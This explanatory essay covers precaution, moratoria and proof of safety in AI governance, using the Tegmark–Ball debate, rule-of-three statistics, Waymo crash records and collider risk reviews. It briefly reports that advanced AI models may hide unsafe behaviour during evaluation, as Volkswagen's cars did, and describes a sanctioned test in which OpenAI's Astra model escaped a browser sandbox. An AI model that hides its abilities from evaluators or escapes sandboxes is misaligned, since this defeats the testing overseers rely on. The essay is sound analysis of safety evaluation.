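# Moratoria, Zero-Risk Demands and the Problem of Proving Safety in AI Governance

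## What do precaution, a moratorium and a demand for zero risk each ask for?

The precautionary principle is a family of rules for acting against a serious threat before science has established that the threat is real. A moratorium suspends an activity until a set date or until a stated condition is met. People who fear a technology often invoke the principle to ask for a moratorium. Their opponents often answer that this amounts to demanding zero risk, which no technology can achieve. Governments, companies and campaigners have had this argument over industrial chemicals, nuclear power, hormone-treated beef, genetically modified food and, in the 2020s, artificial intelligence.

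A typical exchange took place in late 2025, when the podcast host Liron Shapira asked in *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball* whether governments should ban the development of superintelligence (AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks) until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and controllable. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind a public statement calling for such a ban, said yes. He argued that AI companies should have to satisfy independent experts before selling their products, as companies that sell medicines or aeroplanes must. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, said no. "You can't prove a negative," he objected, in the fuller transcript of The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*. He said the US aviation regulator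 asks manufacturers for positive statements about a plane's parts, for example that the metal in a turbine meets a certain technical standard, rather than proof that the plane will never crash. Ball also argued that nobody can find out by speculation whether a superintelligence is safe, so somebody has to build at least large parts of one, which a ban would forbid.

Tegmark agreed with the point about planes. He said he only wanted companies to show that the harms are "small enough to be acceptable", much as a plane maker estimates the flight hours between failures. So neither man was asking for proof of zero risk, and they still disagreed. The demand to "show that it is safe" leaves a lot unspecified, and most of the vocabulary in this field exists to specify it.

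### From Vorsorge to Rio and Wingspread

The precautionary principle took shape in West Germany in the 1970s under the name *Vorsorge*, roughly foresight or taking care in advance. German law already had a duty of danger prevention, which applies when damage is foreseeable with reasonable probability. According to *Precautionary principle* (2021), a page by the German environment agency (Umweltbundesamt), precaution means the state may act earlier, while knowledge of the extent, likelihood or cause of the damage is still incomplete. The Federal Immission Control Act of March 1974 includes both ideas. According to its purpose clause, reproduced in the agency's *Federal Immissions Control Act Event*, the Act is meant to protect people and nature from harmful environmental effects and to keep such effects from arising.

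Andrew Jordan and Timothy O'Riordan, in a history for the World Health Organization, describe how the German government used *Vorsorge* in the 1980s to justify vigorous policies against acid rain and North Sea pollution. The word had no agreed meaning, and one German commentator counted at least 11 senses. In principle it required the authorities to minimise all risks, but in practice they combined it with proportionality, which meant also considering cost and technical feasibility. The idea has remained more sweeping in principle than in practice ever since.

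People usually quote two later texts. One is the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under its Principle 15, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not give a "lack of full scientific certainty" as their reason for putting off cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. The principle rules out that one reason for delay but does not require governments to act. They can still do nothing because a measure costs too much or because the damage would be slight.

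The second text came from a January 1998 meeting at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, where about 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists tried to define the principle. Raffensperger, Tickner and colleagues (1998) printed the result in *The Precautionary Principle*. Under this definition, when an activity threatens people's health or the environment, somebody should take precautions "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established" by science. Whoever proposes the activity, rather than the public, should bear the burden of proof. The process must be open and democratic, and must cover the full range of alternatives, including no action. Unlike Rio, this version does not require that the harm be serious or irreversible, or that the measures be cost-effective, and it creates a duty to act.

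The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks the Rio version is too weak to matter, because everyone already accepts that action need not wait for absolute proof. The philosopher Tanja Rechnitzer doubts this in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*. She points to many historical cases in which there was some evidence of harm, but people argued against regulation because final proof was missing. Judging by those cases, ruling out that argument would have changed decisions.

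### Evidence, threat and remedy

Alan Randall, who wrote a 2011 book on risk and precaution, found that nearly all versions of the precautionary principle fit one form: where there is evidence stronger than E of a threat more serious than T, a remedy more potent than R should be used. A threat's seriousness depends on both how bad the harm would be and how likely it is. Remedies range from monitoring to outright prohibition. Each version sets its own values for E, T and R, and governments and campaigners have chosen very different ones.

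| Version | Evidence (E) | Threat (T) | Remedy (R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| British government, 1990 | Good grounds, short of conclusive knowledge | Significant risk of environmental damage | Limits on use or spread, if likely costs and benefits justify them |
| Rio, 1992 | Less than full certainty | Serious or irreversible damage | Cost-effective measures |
| Wingspread, 1998 | Some causal links still open | Harm to health or the environment | Precautionary measures, with the burden of proof on the proponent |
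| North Sea states, 1990 | No proof of a causal link | Possible damage from toxic substances | Action to avoid the damage |
| Literal zero-risk demand | Any conceivable route to the harm | Any chance of the harm at all | A full stop |

A zero-risk demand is therefore a version of precaution, as Rio is. It sets E near zero and R at the maximum, and a person can reject those two settings without rejecting precaution. The OECD (an organisation of mostly wealthy countries) calls precaution a "continuous variable" in *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition*. For hydrogen fuel, it advises regulators to proceed step by step and experimentally, with more precaution for uses whose dangers are larger or less well understood.

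Randall adds that a good remedy should both protect people and produce evidence about the threat, which bears on Ball's second objection. The more evidence a remedy is likely to produce, the less a regulator needs before using it. A regulator can therefore require testing on fairly weak suspicion, but needs a stronger case for a halt that also stops the research that would settle the question. By the same reasoning, a halt on sale or release that lets contained research continue is easier to defend than a halt on everything.

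### Bans, moratoria, slowdowns and licences

People tend to confuse the stronger remedies. A ban is a prohibition with no planned end, while a moratorium is temporary, at least on paper. A slowdown lets the activity continue at a lower pace. The Wingspread convenors had this in mind when they wrote that "simply slowing down in order to learn more" is sometimes the best course. Licensing forbids an activity except by applicants who have shown that they meet the legal requirements.

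Tegmark's proposal shifted between these within a few minutes. Shapira had described it as a ban, but its text asks for a prohibition that lasts until certain conditions are met, which makes it a moratorium. When Ball objected that no legislature could define superintelligence, Tegmark answered that the law need not mention it. He suggested an "FDA for AI", modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration, that would list the harms society will not accept and require each company to show that its system avoids them. Ball observed, fairly, that this was a licensing regime.

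A moratorium ends only when the whole field meets a condition, which no single company can achieve alone. A licence rewards whoever meets the standard first, and Tegmark relies on that reward to draw money into safety research, as it does in the drug industry. But if nobody can meet the standard, a licensing law has the effect of a ban. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that opposes precautionary rules for AI, deliberately groups these cases together. Its 2019 report describes precautionary policies as those that treat AI as too dangerous to allow, too dangerous unless proven safe, or too dangerous without strict regulation. That description covers both a permanent ban and ordinary rules that leave the technology on sale.

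A precautionary policy can also let an activity continue. A 1989 Massachusetts law requires firms using large amounts of some 900 industrial chemicals to look for substitutes every two years, but not to adopt them. Joel Tickner, writing in the same 1998 collection as the Wingspread statement, reported that from 1990 to 1995 these firms cut their toxic emissions by more than two-thirds and their use of the chemicals by 20 percent. Tickner advocated the approach and gave no comparison with other states, so the law may not have caused all of the reductions. He argues that because nobody can ever know with certainty how much of a chemical is safe, regulators should ask how much of it people can avoid.

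### Who must prove what, and how well

The burden of proof is the duty to produce the evidence, and whoever carries it loses if there is none. The standard of proof is how strong the evidence has to be. One can change without the other. A prosecutor and a person suing a neighbour both carry the burden, but the prosecutor has to meet a much higher standard.

Wingspread shifts the burden of proof but doesn't specify how strong the evidence must be. According to slides from CHE (2013), the Collaborative on Health and the Environment, the common definitions of the principle share this flaw. Critics have tended to assume that the standard is certainty, which Rechnitzer calls a "common misconception". On her reading, the proponent has to show *to a certain threshold* that the activity is safe, whereas previously an opponent had to show to a certain threshold that it was harmful. The threshold has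 to be set separately, and most of the practical dispute is about where to set it.

There can be good reason to shift the burden of proof to companies even when the standard of proof is modest. Under a rule of "safe until proven otherwise", a company can only hurt itself by studying its product's dangers, so it may prefer not to. If it needs evidence to get approval, it has a reason to gather some. The burden can also move between the two sides. In German environmental law, as the Umweltbundesamt describes it, the state first needs plausible or serious indications of a risk, so a bare worry is not enough. The party causing the risk must then refute those indications, though neither side has to prove anything absolutely.

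How high the threshold should be depends partly on how much people know about the possible outcomes and their probabilities. Decision theorists use *risk* in a narrow sense, for cases where people know the possible outcomes and can put probabilities on them, as an insurer can with house fires. Under *uncertainty*, people know the outcomes but have no reliable probabilities. Under *ignorance*, they do not know all the possible outcomes. The European Environment Agency drew twelve lessons from a century of late responses to hazards, and the first was to respond to ignorance as well as to uncertainty and risk. Ignorance is the hardest case for a safety test because a company can only test for harms that somebody has thought of.

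The threshold also depends on whether a false alarm or a missed danger is worse. A false alarm, or type I error, treats a safe thing as dangerous, while a missed danger, or type II error, treats a dangerous thing as safe. Virus-scanning software makes both mistakes, blocking some harmless programs and letting some malicious ones through. With a given amount of evidence, a stricter setting reduces missed dangers but increases false alarms. Researchers usually guard against false alarms, because a false finding that enters the body of knowledge distorts later work. For a regulator deciding on a suspect chemical, a missed danger may be far worse, so several philosophers read the precautionary principle as a preference for false alarms in regulation. John Harris and Søren Holm object that anyone who systematically gives extra weight to evidence of harm will end up with a distorted picture of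 the world. The usual answer is that a regulator can act as if a chemical were harmful without believing that it is, and can drop the assumption when better data arrive, which works as long as someone collects those data.

### Acting too early and acting too late

Even a regulator with a sensible threshold has a problem of timing, now called the Collingridge dilemma after David Collingridge, who described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, it is easy to change course, but nobody can foresee the effects well enough to know whether to. By the time the effects are plain, the technology is part of the economy, and changing it is slow and expensive. Hydroelectric dams are an example. The OECD recounts that they looked like a source of clean power and flood control, and that the damage to fish, marshes and river deltas became a major concern only later.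 Some countries have since been removing dams.

Precaution answers the dilemma by acting early and accepting some false alarms. Its opponents have proposed rival principles that emphasize the benefits lost by restricting technology early. The philosopher Max More's *proactionary principle* starts from the freedom to innovate, counts the benefits a restriction would forgo as losses, and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict. ITIF's similar *innovation principle* holds that most new technologies help society and pose modest risks, so governments should clear the way for them and add guardrails where necessary. Both principles are right that forgone benefits should count. Avoiding nuclear power once looked like the cautious choice, and the OECD asks whether it still is, given climate change. The innovation principle is weaker as a guide to particular cases. The good record of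 most technologies is a reason to permit new ones by default, but it is little evidence about a technology that someone has specific grounds to think is an exception.

Collingridge wanted societies to proceed by small, reversible steps, with flexible designs, so that mistakes would come early and do little damage. He opposed both early prohibition and leaving a technology unchecked. Ball takes a similar position in the debate. He thinks a country should build the technology, let it spread, deal with demonstrated harms through the courts, and write standards once there is experience to base them on. Tegmark accepts this for most technologies, including most AI. People invented the car before the seatbelt, and he thinks that was fine. But the method only works if a society can survive its mistakes and learn from them, and he puts superintelligence in the same category as hydrogen bombs, where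 even one mistake is too many. Ball conceded that lawsuits do little against extreme risks, because the damages could exceed what even the largest companies own, but he doubted that anyone had shown how AI would cause extinction. Their disagreement about precaution therefore depends largely on a factual disagreement about how bad the first serious failure could be.

### Who asks for zero?

Fewer people hold a "strong" precautionary principle than its critics suggest. This version, Sunstein's best-known target, requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk, however speculative the evidence and however high the cost. Since every course of action carries some possible risk, the rule forbids both regulating and not regulating. Randall replies that hardly anyone holds it, because most formulations of the principle apply only when the danger is severe.

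The official texts support Randall. The British government stated in 1999 that the precautionary principle does not limit people to activities that are certain to cause no serious harm. The European Commission wrote in 2000 that precautionary measures should not aim at zero risk, "something which rarely exists". Even the Wingspread convenors wrote that "hazards are a part of life". They wanted proponents to show that a technology was "safe or necessary" and that no better alternative existed. A dangerous technology could pass that test if it was necessary and had no better alternative.

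Many supporters of restrictions on AI also ask for low risk rather than zero risk. Tegmark's model was the nuclear industry, where, as he described the law, a company must calculate that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years before it may start to build. That limit is strict, but it is well above zero. The OECD cites a count of 409 reactors opened in the 32 years before the Chernobyl accident. If 409 reactors each ran exactly at the limit, there would be a meltdown about once every 24 years on average. Engineers can calculate the risk for a reactor because they know its parts and how they fail. Where nobody can measure a risk that small, a demand for very low risk may be as hard to meet as a demand for zero.

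Some texts do literally demand zero risk or proof of safety. The World Charter for Nature, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1982, holds that an activity should not proceed when people do not fully understand its potential adverse effects. The *Precautionary Principle* (2001), a policy of the Sierra Club, an American environmental group, places the burden of proof "as to the harmlessness of the activity" on the proponent. It also repeats Rio's sentence about scientific certainty but omits the word "cost-effective". The policy is only two sentences long and may be worded more loosely than intended, but as written it requires proof of no harm. Congress wrote a zero-risk standard into American law with the Delaney Clause of 1958, which bars food additives found to cause cancer.

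Others demand zero risk only for the worst outcomes. Nassim Taleb and colleagues argued in 2014 that people can weigh costs and benefits in the ordinary way until ruin is at stake, and must then avoid any action that can end in ruin. The philosopher Martin Peterson has formulated a rule of this type, which rules out any option with a non-zero probability of an outcome worse than some fixed level. Limiting the demand to ruin makes it much easier to defend, since nearly all of ordinary life is unaffected, but no easier to satisfy. A probability of exactly zero is rare, so the rule as Peterson wrote it might exclude every option, including doing nothing.

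The clearest zero-risk demand in the AI debate comes from a few activists who want a permanent ban on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches human ability in every area. They argue that no experiment could show that a system smarter than all of humanity will stay safe forever, so nobody should ever build one. They agree with Ball that this proof is impossible but draw the opposite conclusion. A moratorium would be of no use to them because the condition for lifting it could never be met.

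## Why can no one prove that a technology is free of risk?

Some negatives can be proved, so "you can't prove a negative," Ball's objection to Tegmark and a common line in arguments about safety, is false as a general rule. Euclid proved that there is no largest prime number. Outside mathematics, people prove negatives by looking everywhere. Someone who has emptied all six drawers of a desk has shown that the passport is not in it. The difficulty has little to do with grammar either. "This plane will not crash today" is as hard to prove as "this plane will land safely today," though only the first is phrased as a negative.

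Safety is hard to prove because the claim "This product will never cause serious harm" covers every future use, by every user, in circumstances nobody has yet imagined. No number of accident-free days could prove it, because a later accident could still refute it. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) makes this point about AI systems, whose possible inputs and outputs are effectively unlimited, so no finite set of tests can give comprehensive assurance. Similarly, clinical trials cannot cover every kind of patient, as Navaie notes, but doctors still learn a great deal from them.

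People can learn from a trial because it can put an upper limit on a risk, even though it cannot bring that limit down to zero. Anyone can work out the limit by hand, and the calculation shows why very small risks are so hard to rule out.

### What a clean record is worth

Suppose a machine fails with some unknown probability p each time someone uses it, and engineers run it n times without a failure. If the runs are independent, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5 percent. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper bound is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

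A hundred clean trials therefore support a failure rate below about 3 percent. The engineers need about three million clean trials to support a rate below one in a million. If one of the trials fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and they need about 4.7 million trials. They would need infinitely many trials to bring the bound down to zero.

The bound means that if the failure rate were higher than 3/n, n runs without a failure would occur less than one time in twenty. It is not an estimate of the failure rate, since a machine with a hundred clean runs may well be perfect. Nor does it mean that there is a 95 percent probability that the rate is below 3/n.

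To get an actual probability for the failure rate, the engineers need a *prior*, meaning a judgement of how likely each possible rate was before they ran any tests. Bayesian statistics combines the prior with the test results, and when there are no failures the choice of prior matters enormously. Take three people who all watch the same 1,000 clean trials:

- Anna started out thinking that every failure rate from 0 to 1 was equally likely. Her 95 percent bound comes out almost the same as the rule of three's, and she puts the chance of a failure on the next trial at 1/(n + 2), or 1 in 1,002.
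- Ben started out 50 percent confident that the design made failure impossible, and spread the other 50 percent evenly as Anna did. He now puts the chance of a failure on the next trial at about one in a million.
- Carla thought it was a coin toss whether the machine was perfect or failed once in a million uses. The trials have taught her almost nothing, because both kinds of machine would nearly always pass them. She put the chance of a failure at one in two million before the tests, and she still does.

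People with different prior beliefs about a technology's risk soon come to agree when there are many recorded failures. But if there are none, a manufacturer who trusts the design and an outsider who doesn't can look at the same record and, in good faith, estimate risks that differ by a factor of a thousand.

### When the trials mislead

All of this assumes that the trials resemble later use, and often they don't. A year of tests on healthy adults reveals little about a cancer that takes twenty years to appear. The trials may also be less independent than they look. According to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026), the Chinese robotaxi service Apollo Go appeared to shut down suddenly in Wuhan in April 2026, and its cars stopped all over the city, some on freeways. Several crashes seem to have followed. A thousand cars with the same software can share one fault,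 so a thousand days without incident for the fleet may be much weaker evidence of safety than a thousand independent trials.

Products also change. If a company updates its software after two million clean runs, those runs are only partial evidence about the new version. Restarting the count after every update would be too strict, since most of the code carries over, but nobody has a general formula for how much of the old record to keep.

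Adversaries make testing even less reliable, because they do not choose their inputs at random. A lock that opens to one key in a billion will pass any realistic test with random keys, but fail every time against a burglar who has the right key. The product itself can also defeat a test. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and run cleaner while it lasted, so regulators' tests understated the cars' emissions on the road. Navaie warns that advanced AI models may similarly hide unsafe behaviour during an evaluation.

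Finally, some harms would make further trials impossible. Nobody can run three million trials of something that might destroy the world, and a single successful trial shows very little, because the exact 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate after one success is 95 percent.

### 275 million miles

Driverless cars illustrate the rule of three. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research institute, asked how far such cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Americans were dying in road crashes at about 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles. A fleet would have to drive that far without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that its death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years.

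Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has nearly covered that distance. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human at the wheel. But RAND's figure applies to a record with no deaths, and by then at least two people had died in crashes involving Waymo's driverless cars.

The first death was in San Francisco in January 2025. Waymo reported to the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA (2025), that its car was travelling at 0 mph. NBC Bay Area reported that another vehicle had hit the car from behind in a multi-car wreck, and that this was the first deadly collision involving a driverless car. The second death was in Tempe, Arizona, that September. According to Waymo's report to NHTSA (2025), its car was slowing to turn into a parking lot and yielding to a pedestrian when a motorcycle ran into the back of it. A passing car then struck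 the fallen motorcyclist and drove off.

Both deaths should count even though neither looks like Waymo's fault, because the human rate of 1.09 also includes people who died through somebody else's mistake. With two deaths in 271.3 million miles, the 95 percent upper bound is about 2.3 deaths per 100 million miles, more than twice the human rate. Waymo would have needed about 578 million miles in total, with no further deaths, to bring the bound down to 1.09. A third death occurred before it reached that distance. In August 2026 an SUV in Dallas hit a pedestrian and threw him into the lane of a Waymo that had slowed to about 5 mph, as Alvarez (2026) reported in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)*. He struck the side of the car and later died. Police said nobody was at fault. With three deaths, the required distance rises to about 711 million miles.

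The two deaths by June are not evidence that Waymo's cars are dangerous, either. At the human rate, one would expect about three deaths over 271.3 million miles, and chance alone would produce two or fewer about 43 percent of the time. The fatality record is consistent with a fleet that is much safer than human drivers or somewhat worse. Waymo acknowledges that it has too few miles for a meaningful comparison, and it does not report deaths separately. The comparison with RAND's figure is also rough, because the national rate covers rural highways and snow, while Waymo's published comparison covers surface streets in five metropolitan areas without much snow. In addition, a death in a multi-car crash counts in full against the one Waymo involved, whereas the national figures spread it over the miles of all the vehicles in the crash.

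Many safe fleets would also fail RAND's test. A fleet five times safer than human drivers would still have about a 45 percent chance of failing by having at least one death in 275 million miles.

The evidence is much stronger for injuries, which are far more common than deaths. Waymo counts 82 percent fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, the reduction is 95 percent, or about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Both differences are far too large to be chance. These are the company's own calculations, but outsiders have found much the same. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund, found 81 percent fewer injury crashes over about 50 million driverless miles.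 Understanding AI reviewed 78 serious Waymo crashes from August 2025 to March 2026. In 48, another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind, and only one involved a moving Waymo hitting somebody in a way that was plausibly its own fault. The review relied on Waymo's own crash descriptions.

We can reasonably infer from the injury figures that Waymo's cars probably kill fewer people too, since most things that prevent serious injuries also prevent deaths. The inference is weaker for dangers that the cars have rarely or never met. In May 2026, when the fleet had driven more than 220 million miles, Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that on faster roads its cars might slow for a flooded lane but not stop. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway that it was not qualified to use. The car stopped in the right lane, and in the crash that followed,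 a pickup truck went through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. The two passengers who complained of back pain declined to go to the hospital. Waymo also pools the miles from all its software versions, because splitting them would leave too few miles for each.

The record supports the claim that, where they operate, these cars injure far fewer people than human drivers do. It does not show that they are free of risk, and it does not yet establish whether their death rate is as low as that of human drivers.

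### Software that must almost never fail

Some industries aim for failures much rarer than road deaths. Navaie notes that designers in commercial aviation aim for a probability of catastrophic failure below one in a billion per flight hour. By the rule of three, showing that a flight-control program meets that target would take three billion hours of testing without a failure. That is about 340,000 years on one computer, or 340 years on a thousand.

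Two papers published in 1993 explained what this means for software. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini used Bayesian analysis to estimate the chance that a program will keep running without failure when nothing useful is known about it in advance. If it has already run for t hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another s hours without failing is about t/(t + s). A year without failure therefore gives only about an even chance of another, and very little assurance about the next hundred thousand years.

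Ricky Butler and George Finelli, of NASA, reached a similar conclusion with classical statistics. They also considered a popular way around the problem, in which separate teams write versions of the same program and the versions vote. If two versions each fail independently once in 100,000 hours, they will both fail in the same hour only about once in ten billion hours. But people who write programs for the same task may make mistakes on the same hard cases. To show that the versions fail independently at such low rates, engineers would need about as much testing as they had hoped to avoid.

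Software is harder to test for safety than a bridge. A bridge that holds 40 tonnes will also hold 39, but a program that handles one input correctly may fail on the next, and the failure can stay hidden for years. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) gives the example of a search routine in Java's standard libraries. It had been in wide use for nine years before anyone found a bug that appeared only when it searched very large lists.

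Testing alone cannot show that aircraft software meets the target, but that doesn't mean the software is unsafe. The rest of the evidence has to come from how people designed and checked it. For some programs, mathematicians can even prove a negative, such as that no input will make a routine divide by zero. But the proof relies on a description of the program and on assumptions about the hardware, and either may be wrong.

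### When the calculation may be wrong

The same problem affects any risk that people calculate because they cannot test it. Ord and colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute thought it would be naive for a reader to accept an expert study's estimate that a catastrophe has a one in a billion chance of happening. That figure is the chance of a catastrophe *if the experts' argument is sound*, and the chance that it is not sound may be far larger than one in a billion.

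Let X stand for the catastrophe happening, A for the argument being sound, and ¬A for its being flawed. Then:

P(X) = P(A) × P(X|A) + P(¬A) × P(X|¬A)

The overall chance of catastrophe is the sum of two terms. The first is the chance of catastrophe if the experts are right, multiplied by the chance that they are right. The second is the chance of catastrophe if their argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance that it is flawed. If the experts put the risk at one in a billion, a reader might still give their argument a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw. If the chance of catastrophe given such a flaw is also one in a thousand, the first term is just under one in a billion and the second is one in a million. The total is about a thousand times the experts' figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that they made a mistake.

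A one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw is, if anything, too low an estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an analysis of biomedical journals which estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the top ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted. Even hospital staff, who have every reason to be careful, get the dose wrong in roughly 1 to 2 percent of drug administrations.

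An argument can go wrong in its calculations, its model or its underlying theory. NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the theory, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. They predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old when nobody yet knew about radioactivity, which helps to keep the planet warm. (The real figure is about 4.5 billion years.)

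One objection is that an error could just as easily have made the estimate too high. That is true of most estimates, but a figure of one in a billion can rise much further than it can fall. Another objection is that the argument could be used to ban people from dropping pencils, since nobody can be completely certain that doing so won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for a pencil to do this, and that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to be disastrous, so the two possibilities cancel out. They also apply the argument to their own paper. Even if there is a 90 percent chance that they are wrong and people should take experts' figures at face value, the one-in-a-billion estimate still rises to about one in ten million.

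The weak point is P(X|¬A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. Finding a flaw in a proof of safety returns people to what they would have believed without the proof, but it does not make the danger real. The one in a thousand in the example is an illustration, not a measurement. Someone who would put the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion even without the experts' argument also gets a total of one in a billion. The formula therefore shows that a tiny figure is only as good as the reasons for thinking the danger unlikely even if the calculation is wrong. It does not show that calculated risks are large.

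### The collider reviews

This problem arose in practice with particle accelerators, where the feared harm was the destruction of the Earth. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, some people worried that it might create *strangelets*, hypothetical clumps of matter that might convert ordinary atomic nuclei into more strangelets until they had converted the whole planet. Others feared that a collision might shift empty space into a lower energy state, and that the change would spread outwards at the speed of light.

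The main reassurance was the *cosmic-ray argument*. Particles from space have been hitting the Earth, the Moon and the stars for billions of years, many at energies far higher than any accelerator can reach. The Moon has survived an enormous number of these collisions, so they must be harmless, or at least very rarely harmful.

Cosmic rays hitting the Moon may not be representative trials of a collider. Anything they create flies off at high speed and may pass through the Moon without doing damage, whereas two beams meeting head-on in a collider can create products slow enough to linger. In 1999, a team of physicists led by Arnon Dar addressed this by looking at cosmic rays that collide with each other in open space. Any strangelets they made would slow down in the galaxy's magnetic fields, end up inside newly forming stars and make them explode. Astronomers know roughly how often stars explode,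 so the team could put a limit on how often strangelets cause such explosions. They concluded that the risk was below 2 in a billion for each year that RHIC ran.

Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in that argument. If each step had even a 1-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 percent, more than a million times the calculated risk. Adrian Kent pointed out in 2004 that different versions of the paper had misstated the risk figures. Even if the limit were correct, a risk of 2 in a billion per year would mean up to 13 expected deaths for each year of operation in a world of 6.5 billion people.

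Tegmark, the physicist who later debated Ball, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom identified a deeper flaw in 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because even if collisions destroyed most planets, anyone considering the question would be on one that had survived. They corrected for this with a model of when planets form. If such disasters were common, most observers would live on planets that had formed early, but the Earth formed rather late. Their corrected limit on the risk was below one in a trillion per year, lower than the 1999 figure. The case shows that experts can miss a real flaw in an important safety argument, and that finding one does not necessarily mean the danger was greater than they thought.

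The main worry about the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva was microscopic black holes. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano answered it in 2008 with three arguments, each meant to hold if the one before it failed. First, several physical theories imply that such black holes would evaporate almost at once. Second, if they did not evaporate, they would probably keep an electric charge. Charged black holes made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth and other bodies long ago, and those bodies still exist. Third, if black holes were stable and neutral, any that could swallow the Earth quickly would also have swallowed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see.

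Ord and colleagues praised this design because independent arguments are less likely to all be flawed. If three arguments each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and their flaws were unrelated, all three would be flawed only once in a billion cases. In practice the chance is higher, because the same two authors wrote all three and relied on some of the same physics.

Giddings and Mangano gave no number when they concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever". But *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10^−40 in a talk at a conference on catastrophic risks. A probability that small can only be one that assumes the physics is right, and nobody can be that sure of the physics, or even of the arithmetic.

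Ord and colleagues worked out how low the risk had to be by starting from an acceptable number of expected deaths. Suppose society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths in exchange for what the LHC might discover. With 6.5 billion people at stake, the probability that the safety argument is flawed, multiplied by the probability of disaster if it is, must then be below about 1.5 in ten million. If the argument had only a 1-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 percent. They thought nobody had justified a figure that low, and asked for further study by a group that included non-physicists.

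They may have been too strict. For the LHC to destroy the Earth, it would have to be able to make black holes, which requires gravity to behave unusually at short distances. The black holes would then have to survive, lose their charge and grow quickly. Physicists had no positive evidence for any of this, and the need for so many unsupported conditions is a reason to put P(X|¬A) very low, though no one can derive a precise figure from it. The LHC has since run for years without incident, but by Tegmark and Bostrom's reasoning this is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because no one would have survived to record a catastrophe.

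A literal zero-risk standard sets the acceptable number of expected deaths in this calculation to zero, which requires P(X|¬A) × P(¬A) to be exactly zero. More arguments and more checking can make that product smaller but never zero, so no safety review, however good, would have allowed the collider to open.

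## What can be shown about an AI system's dangers before it is released?

AI companies can test a model before they release it, an advantage that the physicists who had to defend the collider did not have. Sometimes a test shows clearly that a model has a dangerous ability. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had experts test its unreleased model Astra against a well-protected web browser. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model found previously unknown flaws, broke out of the browser's sandbox (the barrier that keeps a web page away from the rest of the computer) and ran commands on the machine.

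If Astra had failed, OpenAI would have learned much less. Navaie points out that most AI research tries to show what a system can do, while safety research has to show "what a system cannot be made to do". One success proves that a system can do something, but even after a hundred failures, somebody else might succeed by trying harder or trying something different.

Successes can mislead too, though this doubt is usually easier to settle. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, and OpenAI worried that the model had seen the answers in its training data. OpenAI then built a new test from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. Astra again did far better than its predecessor, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

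When a model fails a test for a dangerous ability, the result is more reassuring if a model with that ability would rarely fail. Suppose the testers think a model is 50 percent likely to have the ability. If their methods would reveal it nine times in ten where it exists, a failure lowers the probability to about 9 percent. If their methods would reveal it only half the time, a failure lowers it to 33 percent. A genuine success raises it to nearly 100 percent in either case. Researchers call the effort to bring out the most a model can do *elicitation*, and better elicitation makes a failure stronger evidence that the model lacks the ability.

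### Why a dangerous model might fail

Testers may not bring out everything a model can do. In October 2024, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, admitted that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The admission appears in its public log of changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety rules it first published in 2023. Anthropic thought it was unlikely to have badly underestimated its models' abilities.

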